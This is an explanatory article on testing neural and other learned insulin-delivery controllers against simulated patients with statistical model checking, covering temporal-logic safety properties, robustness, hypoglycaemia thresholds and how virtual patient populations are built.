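# Testing learned controllers in medical devices on simulated patients with statistical model checking

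## The device, the simulated patient and the statistical test

A closed-loop medical device repeatedly measures a patient, computes a treatment and delivers it, without waiting for a person to approve each step. Examples include insulin pumps that respond to a glucose sensor and implantable defibrillators, which monitor the heart's rhythm and give a shock when they detect a dangerous one. The controller is the part that turns measurements into a dose or a shock. Engineers used to write every controller by hand, but in a few recent devices the controller is a neural network. Its behaviour comes from fitting a large set of numbers to data or simulations, and an engineer can learn very little from reading those numbers about what it will do in a given patient.

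Before such a device is used on people, its developers can connect the controller to a computer model of a patient and run thousands of simulations, each with a different simulated patient. Statistical model checking uses the results to make a claim about risk, such as that a dangerous fall in glucose occurs in fewer than one night in a thousand, and puts an upper limit on the chance that the claim is wrong. The claim is about simulated nights, and the hard part of the subject is determining how well it applies to real ones.

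### The closed loop in insulin delivery

In type 1 diabetes the pancreas no longer secretes the insulin that controls blood glucose, so the person has to supply it from outside. Automated insulin delivery does part of this with a glucose sensor under the skin, a controller, and a pump that infuses rapid-acting insulin under the skin. The controllers in approved systems adjust the dose every 5 to 10 minutes, according to the review *Closed-loop therapy*. The patient's body is part of the loop, since insulin lowers glucose, the sensor detects the change, and the controller responds.

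Both ends of the loop are slow. The sensor sits in the fluid between cells, so its reading trails the blood, and the lag matters most when glucose is moving fast, after a meal or during exercise. As for the insulin, Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, put its onset at about 10 to 15 minutes and its peak at one to two hours. Suppose glucose climbs after dinner and the controller responds. For a good while the sensor shows little effect, and a controller that looked only at the latest reading would keep adding insulin. Then the doses act together and glucose falls too far. The pump can stop at that point, but it cannot take back what is already under the skin, so the person has to eat sugar and wait. (Some experimental devices carry a second hormone, glucagon, that raises glucose.)

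A controller that gives too much insulin is a more urgent danger than one that gives too little, because an overdose can kill a patient overnight. Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues point out in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas* that too much insulin can cause seizures, coma or death. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and over years high glucose damages the kidneys, eyes and nerves.

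These delays also help explain why most commercial systems are still "hybrid". The device works on its own between meals, and the wearer tells it about each meal, usually by entering an estimate of the carbohydrate.

### Kinds of controller

A rule-based controller follows instructions that an expert wrote, such as "stop the pump when glucose falls below this level". Fuzzy logic is a variant in which a rule can apply to a degree. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds up how far glucose is from its target, how much error has accumulated and how fast glucose is changing. The version that Cameron and colleagues study also subtracts a term for insulin still active in the body. Model predictive control uses a model of the patient to forecast the effects of possible doses and chooses the dose with the best forecast. A neural controller uses a neural network to compute a dose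 from recent measurements.

Approved systems mostly use the older kinds. Developers have three reasons for wanting a network, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-supported reason for using a learned controller is that it needs less computation. Model predictive control has to solve an optimisation problem every few minutes, which is demanding for the chip in an insulin pump. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a trial in which a network replaced the university's own advanced algorithm. Fifteen adults spent 20 hours on each. Time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, was 86% with the network and 87% with the original, and the network needed a sixth of the computation. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin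 Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network in a later system, AIDANET, takes up 11 Kb of storage, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version. It also reports a retrospective analysis in which 99% of AIDANET's small automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units of insulin.

Developers also want to ask less of the wearer. People forget to announce meals or misjudge the carbohydrate, and their glucose control after eating suffers. AIDANET kept its users in range 67.7% of the time without meal announcements, but the trial had six participants, who each used the system for one week. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that cope with unannounced meals, and many of those algorithms use hand-written rules or conventional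 control theory rather than a network.

The remaining reason is adaptation to the individual. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia centre behind the 2024 trial, says that a network can learn from the data of the person wearing the device. This is still more a plan than a result, and it complicates testing, because a controller that keeps learning after the test is no longer quite the one that passed.

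### From exhaustive checking to random runs

Model checking is a well-established way to show that a design meets a precise requirement. The checker explores everything a mathematical model of the system can do and reports any sequence of events that breaks the requirement. If there is none, the requirement holds for the model in every case, with no statistics involved. The method suits digital hardware, which has a finite number of states that the checker can, in principle, visit in full.

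Exhaustive checking works much less well for a pump attached to a body. The patient model that Cameron and colleagues use has 10 continuously varying quantities. Dividing each into only 100 levels gives 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, before counting the controller's memory, meals or sensor errors. Symbolic methods avoid some of this by handling whole regions of states at once, but when Cameron and colleagues surveyed them in 2015, the mature ones could handle only linear systems, in which effects add up in simple proportion, and glucose and insulin do not behave that way. Yang, Gu and Jiang (2021) also warn, in *Model-based Pre-clinical Trials for Medical Devices Using Statistical Model Checking*, that exhaustive checking of a device together with its patient may not scale to more complex device algorithms.

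*Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) has since presented an insulin controller with a mathematical safety guarantee, but the guarantee holds for a simpler model of the patient. For the detailed 13-state simulator that researchers normally use, the paper reports simulations of six virtual patients instead of a proof. None of the six had low glucose while fasting, and none had severely low glucose with three meals a day. The paper calls extending the proof to the detailed model "an open problem".

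Statistical model checking tests a random sample of runs instead of every possible case. It checks each run against the requirement and uses the tally to decide whether the failure probability (the chance that a randomly drawn run breaks the requirement) is below some limit. The test can pass a controller that fails too often or reject one that is good enough. The tester sets a maximum probability for each mistake beforehand, and the method keeps simulating until it can meet both bounds. These bounds do not cover controllers whose failure probability is very close to the limit.

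Younes and Simmons put the idea into this form in 2002, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. They used a method from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) for checking results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough, without fixing the number of observations in advance. This is rarely practical in a clinical trial of an implant, where each patient's enrolment can last years, but it is easy with simulations.

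Statistical model checking requires only the ability to run the system. The controller can be a set of rules or a neural network, because the checker doesn't use its internals. *SMC-ES* (2026), for instance, applies the method to pre-trained neural controllers in MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research.

*Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes two drawbacks of the method. Its answer may be wrong, and the number of runs grows very large when the tester wants high accuracy. A less obvious restriction, which matters more for medicine, is that the method works only when everything uncertain has a probability. An exhaustive checker can use the statement that dinner contains between 50 and 150 grams of carbohydrate, because it would try the whole range. For a statistical checker, somebody also has to supply how often each size of dinner occurs.

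### One run from start to finish

Cameron and colleagues describe an overnight scenario in enough detail to follow. They used it for falsification, in which an optimiser searches for inputs that break the requirement, so they give only ranges for the inputs. For statistical model checking, we also assume a probability distribution over each range.

The program first draws a patient. A simulated patient is a set of equations for how food, insulin and glucose interact, with specific values for parameters such as insulin sensitivity. These values come from a patient distribution, which may exclude unusual patients. *High-performance Uncertainty Quantification in Large-scale Virtual Clinical Trials of Closed-loop Diabetes Treatment* (2022), for example, draws most of its parameters from published distributions but keeps only patients whose normally distributed parameters lie within one standard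 deviation of the mean. This leaves out patients with more extreme values, who are arguably the ones a safety test needs most.

Next the program draws the night's events at random. The simulation starts at 7 pm. Dinner comes within the first hour and contains 50 to 150 grams of carbohydrate. The wearer takes insulin for it manually, up to 15 minutes early or late. The controller switches on between 40 and 60 minutes after the start. Between 10 pm and midnight there may be a snack of up to 40 grams. The program also draws a sensor error between −20 and +20 mg/dL for every five minutes of the night, and these errors make up most of the roughly 130 numbers that define the night.

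Then the simulation runs. Suppose the simulated blood glucose at 10:15 pm is 142 mg/dL and the error drawn for that moment is −12, so the controller receives a reading of 130. It computes an infusion rate, which the pump holds for five minutes. The equations then calculate the body's state at 10:20, when the controller gets its next reading. This repeats until 7 am, for more than 130 decisions in all, each affecting a body that still contains insulin from earlier ones.

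Finally, the program checks the run against the scenario's requirements. One is that glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL between minute 100 and minute 700 (8:40 pm to 6:40 am). The late start gives the controller time to settle. In model checking, this is a property, a requirement precise enough that every run either meets it or violates it. The check uses the exact glucose value in the simulated blood, not the sensor reading. If the true value falls to 68 at 3 am, the run fails, even if the sensor showed 85 throughout.

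That whole night yields a single pass or fail. The program then starts over with a new patient and a new night. Computers can repeat this many times. *A one-size-fits-all artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes* (2022) simulated a million participants for 52 weeks each. Yang and colleagues follow the same steps for defibrillators, replacing the glucose equations with a model of the heart's electrical activity.

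### A guarantee about the simulator

If ten thousand runs all pass, it follows, with the stated confidence, that failures are rare among runs that use this patient distribution and these meals, sensor errors and equations. The calculation does not measure how closely any of these resemble real life. Another million runs would tighten the bound on the failure rate but would not reduce the model error, which is the difference between how the simulator and real patients behave under the same treatment.

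Errors in a patient model do not necessarily make a device look better than it is. In their review of meal-detection algorithms, Ibrahim and colleagues found that tests in simulation generally reported more false alarms than tests in people. The comparison is between different studies of different algorithms, so it is weak evidence about any one simulator, but it is a reason not to assume that devices always perform better on simulated patients.

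The problem gets sharper when the controller learned its behaviour in a simulator. An engineer who tunes a PID controller on simulated patients adjusts a handful of numbers to suit them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, can adjust many thousands. In *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, a network learns by interacting with a patient simulator: it receives the recent history of glucose and doses, chooses an action, observes the simulated response and gradually improves. (The design adds model predictive control and a separate safety controller, partly because its developers do not want to rely on the network alone.)

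If such a simulator clears insulin from the body somewhat faster than real people do, training will favour generous doses after meals, because the simulated surplus disappears before it does harm. The finished controller will then pass run after run in the same simulator. In a real person, the insulin lingers and glucose drops overnight. The test misses this because it contains the same error as the training, not because of bad luck or a small sample. The training also steered the controller towards doses that are safe only because of that error.

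How exposed a network is to this depends on how it was trained. The Virginia network and AIDANET both imitate an existing algorithm, so their developers can give the network and the original algorithm the same inputs and compare the doses, without a simulated patient. A controller trained from scratch by reinforcement learning has no original to compare it with.

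## Writing the safety requirement as a property that a run can pass or fail

In the overnight scenario of Cameron and colleagues, a simulated night fails if glucose drops to 68 mg/dL even briefly at 3 am, though a doctor might see nothing worth treating in the same curve. The doctor wants the controller to avoid causing dangerous lows during sleep, but a program cannot check that until somebody decides how low is dangerous, for how long, and between which hours. These decisions can change the measured failure probability from about zero to more than 90%, so they deserve as much care as the statistics.

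### Three operators and a time window

Engineers usually write such requirements in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things happen. Signal temporal logic, the version for continuously varying quantities, starts from comparisons such as "glucose ≥ 70", which are true or false at each moment. It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds three operators. Each has a time window, here in minutes counted from the moment of evaluation:

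- *always*[a, b] P is true if P holds at every moment of the window.
- *eventually*[a, b] P is true if P holds at one moment of the window or more.
- P *until*[a, b] Q is true if Q holds at some moment of the window and P holds at every moment before that.

*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives "eventually" and "always" from "until", so "until" would be enough by itself. "Eventually P" means that something trivially true holds until P does, and "always P" means that "not P" never happens.

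The first five rows below come from Cameron and colleagues, who use a closely related logic. Minute 0 is 7 pm. The last two are further examples in the same style.

| Clinical aim | Property |
|---|---|
| Never below a floor | always[100, 700] (glucose ≥ 70) |
| Never above a ceiling | always[100, 700] (glucose ≤ 350) |
| Not too high on waking | always[600, 700] (glucose ≤ 200) |
| No insulin from the controller when glucose is already low | always[100, 700] (if glucose ≤ 90, then infusion rate = 0) |
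| No prolonged high | not eventually[200, 600] always[0, 180] (glucose ≥ 240) |
| Back in range three hours after a meal | always[0, 480] (if a meal starts, then always[180, 240] (70 ≤ glucose ≤ 180)) |
| Pump stays off until glucose recovers | always[100, 640] (if glucose < 60, then (infusion rate = 0) until[0, 60] (glucose ≥ 80)) |

Ruling out a prolonged high takes one operator inside another. The inner "always" is true at a given moment if glucose stays at 240 or more for the next three hours. The outer "not eventually" means that a run passes only if the inner condition is never true between minutes 200 and 600.

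It is easy to mistranslate a requirement such as "glucose is back in range within three hours of a meal". The property in the table requires glucose to stay in range for an hour, starting three hours after the meal begins. The more obvious property, "eventually[0, 180] (70 ≤ glucose ≤ 180)", is too weak because glucose is often in range when the meal starts, before the food has had any effect, and the run then passes at minute 0 whatever happens afterwards.

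The notation isn't specific to glucose. For a defibrillator, the comparisons would concern heart rhythms and shocks.

### By how much a run passes or fails

A night with a lowest glucose of 71 and one with a lowest glucose of 110 both pass a floor of 70, but they differ in robustness, a signed distance that is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. A program can compute robustness by starting with the innermost parts of the property and working outwards. For "glucose ≥ 54" at one moment, it is glucose minus 54. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the values they cover, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest.

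Consider 40 minutes of an invented night:

| Time | 3:00 | 3:05 | 3:10 | 3:15 | 3:20 | 3:25 | 3:30 | 3:35 | 3:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 74 | 66 | 58 | 53 | 51 | 52 | 57 | 64 | 72 |
| Glucose − 54 | 20 | 12 | 4 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 10 | 18 |

For the property "always (glucose ≥ 54)", the robustness is the smallest number in the bottom row, −3. The run fails by 3 mg/dL.

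The property "not eventually always[0, 15] (glucose < 54)" forbids only lows that last at least 15 minutes. Each 15-minute window contains four values, counting both ends. A single value of 54 or more interrupts a low, so the program takes the largest margin in each window. The six windows give 20, 12, 4, 3, 10 and 18. The smallest of these is 3, from the window that starts at 3:15, so the same night passes by 3 mg/dL.

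Robustness shows how large an error in the simulated glucose can be without changing the verdict. Any glucose curve that differs from the simulated one by less than the robustness value at every moment gets the same verdict. The invented night would still pass the second property if the patient's real glucose differed from the simulated curve by up to 2 mg/dL throughout, but an error of 4 mg/dL could make it fail. Robustness does not show how large the simulator's errors actually are.

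Robustness is a poor measure of harm, though, because one extreme moment can determine it. In *Signal Convolution Logic*, Silvetti, Nenzi and colleagues (2018) sampled simulated days under a PID controller and looked for the worst one. When they ranked the days by robustness against "always above 70", the worst day fell 13 mg/dL below 70 and spent 189 minutes there. When they instead used a property that tolerates lows for up to 5% of the day, the worst was a different day that fell only 11 mg/dL below 70 but stayed below 70 for 309 minutes.

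Basic statistical model checking keeps only the sign of the robustness and counts failures. The size matters more in falsification, where the optimiser uses it to measure progress towards a violation.

### Choices that change the answer

Clinicians have two standard levels of low glucose that could set the threshold. *Continuous glucose monitoring and metrics for clinical trials* (Battelino, Alexander and colleagues, 2022), an international consensus statement, treats 54 to 69 mg/dL as an alert level and anything below 54 as clinically significant, requiring immediate attention. Hospitals do not apply these levels uniformly. In *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* (2026), 73 hospitals listed a low glucose value for urgently notifying a doctor about an adult patient. Of these, 51 set it below 54 and only one set it at 70.

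The choice of glucose threshold can determine whether a controller passes. Silvetti and colleagues estimated the probability that their simulated patient would spend at least 3% of a day, about 43 minutes, at or below a given glucose level. With the same controller and the same distribution of meals, the probability was 0.00 at 60 mg/dL, 0.20 at 65 and 0.91 at 70.

The minimum duration required for a low to count as an episode also affects the result. Battelino and colleagues require 15 minutes, but other groups have required 20. In *Exploring the impact of different definitions of level 1 and level 2*, Koutroukas, Thomas and colleagues (2025) applied both rules to ten weeks of sensor data from 599 people with insulin-treated diabetes. The 15-minute rule gave 1.37 episodes below 54 mg/dL per week, 27% more than the 1.08 given by the 20-minute rule.

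Even "15 minutes" is ambiguous when glucose is recorded every five minutes. The invented night has three values in a row below 54. A program that counts each value as five minutes finds a 15-minute low and fails the run. A program that requires 15 minutes between the first and last low values needs four values, so it passes the run. Drawing straight lines between the points gives a low of 13 minutes. A simulator can avoid most of this problem by recording glucose every minute.

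A longer time horizon gives the controller more chances to fail. If a controller fails on 1 night in 1,000 and the nights are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 31%. A limit on the probability of failure therefore means little without the period it covers, such as a night or a year. The requirement also needs to specify which hours count as night. Battelino and colleagues define night as midnight to 5:59 am, which excludes a glucose low at 11 pm caused by too much insulin at dinner.

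The remaining choice is between true blood glucose, which the overnight scenario checks, and the sensor's reading. True glucose is the better basis for a safety property because a lack of it starves the brain. Sensors are least precise at low glucose, and some common drugs bias them. Battelino and colleagues note that paracetamol can make certain sensors read high enough to miss a clinically significant low. Typical sensors are off by 8% to 14% on average across all levels. At 54 mg/dL, even an 8% error is more than 4 mg/dL, larger than either margin in the invented night.

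Random sensor error especially affects properties without a duration, since one bad reading is enough to trigger them. When Silvetti and colleagues added noise to their simulated curves, 98% of days appeared to touch 55 mg/dL at some point, which made the property useless for telling days apart. They also tested how often each property's verdict on a noisy curve matched the momentary property's verdict on the clean one. The verdicts matched 56% of the time for the momentary property and 78% for the one that required 3% of the day.

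Clinical trials outside a hospital usually rely on sensor readings alone. To compare a simulated failure rate with a trial's, the tester has to simulate the sensor as well and apply the trial's definition of failure to the simulated readings.

### Good averages and bad nights

Diabetes trials mostly report the share of time glucose spends in each range. For most adults, Battelino and colleagues recommend a time in range above 70%, with less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL. These targets suit long-term management but are much too loose to rule out a rare severe low.

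Clinicians normally assess these percentages over 14 days, and 1% of 14 days is 3 hours and 21 minutes. A person could therefore spend 3 hours and 20 minutes below 54 mg/dL in a single night and still meet the target, with excellent time in range. That is longer than the 150 minutes of continuous low glucose that Cameron and colleagues forbid in a separate property because of the risk of seizures. Averaging over patients makes such a night even harder to detect. If one of 100 simulated adults has one and the others never go below 54, the group's average time below 54 is about 0.01%.

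The Glycemia Risk Index is a single number that gives extra weight to very low and very high glucose. The weights are based on how 330 clinicians judged two-week glucose records. The index is more sensitive to lows than time in range is, but it still summarises the whole record, so thirteen good nights can offset a bad one.

Training can introduce the same weakness into a learned controller. In the standard form of safe reinforcement learning, the algorithm maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected total of a penalty below a limit. These expected values are averages over runs, so a policy can satisfy the limit and still do very badly in a small share of runs. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests this form of learning on diabetes treatment.

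Time in range can be a pass/fail property if the tester applies the limit to each run. Standard temporal logic cannot express this because it has no operator for adding up separate stretches of time. Chen and colleagues add such an operator and use it to write the clinical targets as properties of a single day. In one of their simulated days, glucose exceeds 180 mg/dL three times, for 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The total of 380 minutes is more than 25% of the day, so the run fails, though none of the three highs would have failed it alone. For rare lows, a property about continuous time below 54 mg/dL is still more direct.

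### A random night or a particular patient

Once each night is marked as a pass or a fail, the tester can ask how likely a random patient is to have a failure on a random night, and how many patients have an individual failure rate that is too high. These two questions are easy to confuse.

Suppose 1% of patients fail on 5% of their nights and the rest never fail. The probability of failure on a random patient-night is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%, so the controller passes a limit of 0.1%. But each patient in that 1% has a dangerous low on about 18 nights a year, and this can't be seen in the average, no matter how many runs are added.

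The average failure rate limits how many patients can have a much higher rate. If the average is at most 0.1%, then at most 0.001 / 0.05 = 2% of patients can fail on 5% of nights or more, since a larger group would push the average over the limit by itself. The bound is weaker for milder failure rates, and allows up to half of all patients to fail at twice the limit.

A per-patient claim doesn't guarantee a low average failure rate either. If 99% of patients are exactly at the 0.1% limit and the remaining 1% fail every night, the average is about 1.1%.

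Real patients do differ this much under ordinary treatment. *Factors Associated With Progression From Level 1 to Level 2 Sensor‑Detected Hypoglycaemia* (2026) reports on 425 people from the same ten-week study that Koutroukas and colleagues used. The number of low-glucose episodes per person ranged from 2 to 251, with a median of 47. Some of this spread may come from differences in how long people wore the sensor. It might also be narrower with automated insulin delivery, which none of them used, but it would be optimistic to assume that a controller makes everyone equally safe.

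Trials already report some results per patient, such as the share of participants who spend less than 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal verification method with the same structure. The method repeatedly draws random parameters for a Markov decision process, a model that moves at random between states in response to actions, and checks each resulting model against a temporal-logic requirement. The results give a bound on the probability that a newly drawn model meets the requirement. In the paper's experiments, several thousand draws were enough for tight bounds. For a glucose simulator, checking one model means estimating one patient's failure rate, which takes many simulated nights.

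### A requirement for a neural insulin controller

Take a neural insulin controller that works overnight in the scenario of Cameron and colleagues. A run fails if true blood glucose stays below 54 mg/dL for 15 minutes or more between minutes 100 and 700. With glucose recorded every minute, the property is:

not eventually[100, 685] always[0, 15] (glucose < 54)

The outer window ends at minute 685 so that the last 15-minute stretch finishes at minute 700. The controller meets the requirement if its probability of failure, for a patient and a night both drawn at random, is at most 1 in 1,000.

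The figure of 1 in 1,000 is illustrative and does not come from a regulator or a clinical guideline. Among 100,000 wearers, a controller exactly at this limit would allow about 100 such lows a night. That rate would still be far lower than many people experience now. The participants studied by Koutroukas and colleagues had more than one sensor-detected episode of this kind per week, counting both day and night.

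## Building simulated patients and sampling from them

The requirement of at most 1 failure in 1,000 applies to a patient and a night drawn at random, so the failure probability depends on the distributions used for the draws as directly as on the equations that describe the patient's body. The equations are based on decades of physiology research, but the distributions usually have much less evidence behind them, and some include guesses.

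### Inside the Hovorka model

Most simulators of diabetes treatment are built from compartments. A compartment is an imaginary tank in which a substance is evenly mixed, and the model's equations give the rates at which the substance flows in and out. The Hovorka model tracks ten quantities: insulin under the skin (two compartments), insulin in the blood, three effects of insulin, food in the gut (two compartments) and glucose in the body (two compartments). *Large-scale Virtual Clinical Trials of Closed-loop Treatments* (Ritschel, Reenberg and Jørgensen, 2022) adds an eleventh, glucose in the fluid that the sensor measures.

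Insulin from the pump enters the first compartment under the skin:

dS<sub>1</sub>/dt = u − S<sub>1</sub>/τ

Here S<sub>1</sub> is the amount of insulin in that compartment, dS<sub>1</sub>/dt is its rate of change, u is the pump's infusion rate, and τ is the absorption time in minutes. The outflow S<sub>1</sub>/τ goes into a second compartment, which empties into the blood in the same way. With two compartments, absorption peaks τ minutes after a dose, whereas with one it would be fastest immediately. In *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, Resalat, El Youssef and colleagues (2019) set τ to 55 minutes, which leaves 36% of a dose under the skin after two hours. A τ of 80 minutes would leave 56%.

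Once in the blood, insulin disappears quickly. At the elimination rate that Resalat and colleagues use, half is gone in five minutes. Its effects last longer. Insulin moves glucose from the blood into other tissues, makes those tissues use it, and suppresses the liver's glucose output. The three effects have equations of the same form. For the use of glucose in tissues, it is:

dx<sub>2</sub>/dt = k<sub>a2</sub>(S<sub>f2</sub>I − x<sub>2</sub>)

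Here I is the insulin concentration in the blood, x<sub>2</sub> is the strength of the effect, k<sub>a2</sub> sets how quickly the effect follows the insulin, and S<sub>f2</sub> is the insulin sensitivity. If I stays constant, x<sub>2</sub> settles at S<sub>f2</sub>I, so a patient with twice the sensitivity gets twice the effect from the same insulin. With the Oregon values, this effect halves about every 12 minutes once the insulin is gone, while the effect on movement into tissues takes nearly two hours.

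All of this feeds into the equation for glucose:

dQ<sub>1</sub>/dt = U + k<sub>12</sub>Q<sub>2</sub> + P(1 − x<sub>3</sub>) − x<sub>1</sub>Q<sub>1</sub> − F − R

- Q<sub>1</sub> is the glucose in the blood and Q<sub>2</sub> the glucose in other tissues, which flows back at the rate k<sub>12</sub>.
- U is the glucose arriving from the gut.
- P is what the liver would produce without any insulin, and x<sub>3</sub> is insulin's suppression of it.
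- x<sub>1</sub> is insulin's effect on the movement of glucose out of the blood.
- F is the glucose that the brain and some other tissues use without needing insulin.
- R is the loss through the kidneys, which starts above 162 mg/dL.

Dividing Q<sub>1</sub> by the volume in which glucose is distributed gives the blood glucose concentration, which the safety property checks.

Modelers must choose which parameters differ between simulated patients, because the equations do not determine this. In their insulin-only population, Resalat and colleagues vary body weight and the three insulin sensitivities and keep everything else fixed. Ritschel and colleagues vary every parameter except the sensor's delay. Everyone in the Resalat population absorbs insulin at the same speed, so a safety test on it would not reveal that a controller endangers people who absorb insulin slowly.

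### The UVA/Padova simulator

The simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua is the best known in the field, partly because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal tests. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* reports that it has 13 differential equations and 36 physiological parameters per patient. Its submodels cover glucose in blood and tissue, insulin in the blood and liver, digestion, the liver's glucose output, glucose loss through the kidneys, and absorption of insulin from under the skin. It also simulates particular sensors and pumps, including their errors.

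Some of its mechanisms differ from Hovorka's. In the Hovorka model, the tissues' insulin-driven use of glucose rises in proportion to the glucose they contain. In the UVA/Padova model it levels off:

use = (V<sub>m0</sub> + V<sub>mx</sub>X) G<sub>t</sub> / (K<sub>m0</sub> + G<sub>t</sub>)

G<sub>t</sub> is the glucose in the tissue, and X is the insulin action there relative to the patient's usual level. V<sub>m0</sub> is the tissue's capacity to use glucose at that usual level, V<sub>mx</sub> is the capacity that each unit of X adds, and K<sub>m0</sub> is the amount of glucose at which use reaches half of capacity. The same dose at very high glucose can therefore have different effects in the two simulators.

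The simulator has also changed over the years. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes a version that models low glucose better and includes glucagon. According to the review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions produced the same glucose curve for a given meal at breakfast and at dinner. The 2017 version lets insulin sensitivity vary over the day and adds the "dawn phenomenon", an early-morning rise in glucose.

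To make the original patients, researchers took a distribution of parameters estimated in 204 people without diabetes and modified it to represent type 1 diabetes. They then drew 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children from the joint distribution, which describes how much each parameter varies and how the parameters vary together. According to Resalat and colleagues, the researchers made the adults first, then made children with higher insulin sensitivity and adolescents with lower insulin sensitivity.

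Most published tests use far fewer patients. Version 3.2 of the software comes with 10 patients per age group according to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*, and 11 according to *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies*. Simglucose, a free Python version, has 30 patients. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested its reinforcement-learning controller on Simglucose's ten adults and ten children, but left out the adolescents, the group with the lowest insulin sensitivity.

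### Where a patient distribution comes from

The most direct way to obtain a distribution is to fit the model to many real people and see how the fitted parameters vary. In *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ren and Kouzel (2022) carried out the fitting step using ten days of records from each of five participants in a clinical trial. They fed the recorded insulin doses into the simulator and looked for the parameters that made simulated glucose match measured glucose most closely. However, quite different parameter values can give nearly the same glucose curve, so some of the apparent variation between people comes from the fitting.

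*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hepatitis B study that illustrates the whole procedure. Researchers fitted a model of the disease to data from 386 patients and drew 100,000 simulated patients from the resulting distribution. They rejected about 12% as physiologically infeasible, calibrated the rest so that a key blood marker had the same distribution as in real patients, and ran the simulated trial on 32,000 of them.

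Insulin simulators often use a quicker method based on published averages. Ritschel and colleagues draw Hovorka parameters from normal distributions with published means and variances, and apply the same one-standard-deviation cut-off as *High-performance Uncertainty Quantification in Large-scale Virtual Clinical Trials of Closed-loop Diabetes Treatment*. A normally distributed parameter falls within that cut-off 68% of the time, so if ten independent parameters all have to, only about 2% of draws survive, and each parameter keeps about half of its original spread. Ritschel and colleagues also discard patients who need less than 0.4 units of background insulin an hour, although people with very low insulin needs are among those an overdose of a given size would hurt most.

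Resalat and colleagues built their Oregon population from insulin sensitivities measured in people without diabetes. They cut these by 60%, which brought the simulated patients' daily insulin close to the average of about 45 units in their clinical data, and then drew each patient's sensitivities from normal distributions around the reduced values. For the sensitivity S<sub>f2</sub>, the standard deviation is 40% of the mean, so about 6 draws in 1,000 are negative. In a patient with a negative value, insulin would make tissues release glucose. To catch such cases, the researchers ran two tests on each simulated patient. Glucose had to settle above 300 mg/dL without insulin in one, and fall to a low level on 15 units an hour in the other. Of 100 patients, 99 passed both. For a second population, which can also receive glucagon, they added two tests of the response to that hormone, and 90 of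 100 patients passed all four.

In *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, Simalatsar (2023) uses a simpler way to avoid negative values in simulated patients for anaesthesia, multiplying the population average of each parameter by a random factor that is always positive. The paper describes a test of controllers for propofol, a drug that keeps patients unconscious during surgery. The patient model has three compartments for the drug and a fourth for its effect in the brain. The 1,000 patients were all 36-year-old women who weighed 70 kg and were 170 cm tall, so the cohort contained only the variation between people of the same age, sex and size. That variation is large enough that a prediction from the average model can be off by up to 100% for some individuals. Simalatsar also mentions automatic fluid resuscitation, the replacement of lost fluid,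 as one of the closed-loop devices that the FDA discussed in 2015. Simulated patients for that device would need a model of the circulation instead.

### Why parameters must vary together

Physiological parameters depend on one another in ways that are mostly undocumented. *Generating T1DM Virtual Patients for In Silico Clinical Trials* (Calabrese, Mancini and colleagues, 2019) explains that choosing parameter values at random ignores these dependencies, and so usually produces behaviour that no human body could show.

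Independent draws also make some real patients too rare. Two of the Oregon sensitivities describe insulin's effect on moving glucose into tissues and on using it there. A patient in the top 5% for both responds unusually strongly to insulin and is easy to overdose. If the two sensitivities are independent, 1 patient in 400 is like this, but with the 75% correlation that Resalat and colleagues use, the share is about 1 in 45. A test with independent draws would therefore include these patients about a ninth as often as it should. About 1 in 200 of its simulated patients would be in the top 5% for one sensitivity and the bottom 5% for the other, a combination rarer than one in a million under the correlation.

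However, Resalat and colleagues call both the 75% and the 25% correlation between tissue use and liver suppression "ad-hoc". They chose these figures rather than estimating them from patients. If a controller fails mainly in people with two high sensitivities, the measured failure probability depends heavily on the chosen correlations. A tester can at least repeat the test with several plausible correlations and report how much the failure probability changes.

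### Searching for every possible patient

Calabrese and colleagues work around the missing correlations by trying to find every plausible patient. They use a simpler glucose model from the device maker Medtronic and start from parameters fitted to one real person. Their program generates new parameter values and simulates three situations: normal treatment, half the insulin with three times the carbohydrate, and three times the insulin with half the carbohydrate. It keeps a candidate if the resulting curves have a similar shape to the real person's. This filters out impossible parameter combinations without requiring a formula for them.

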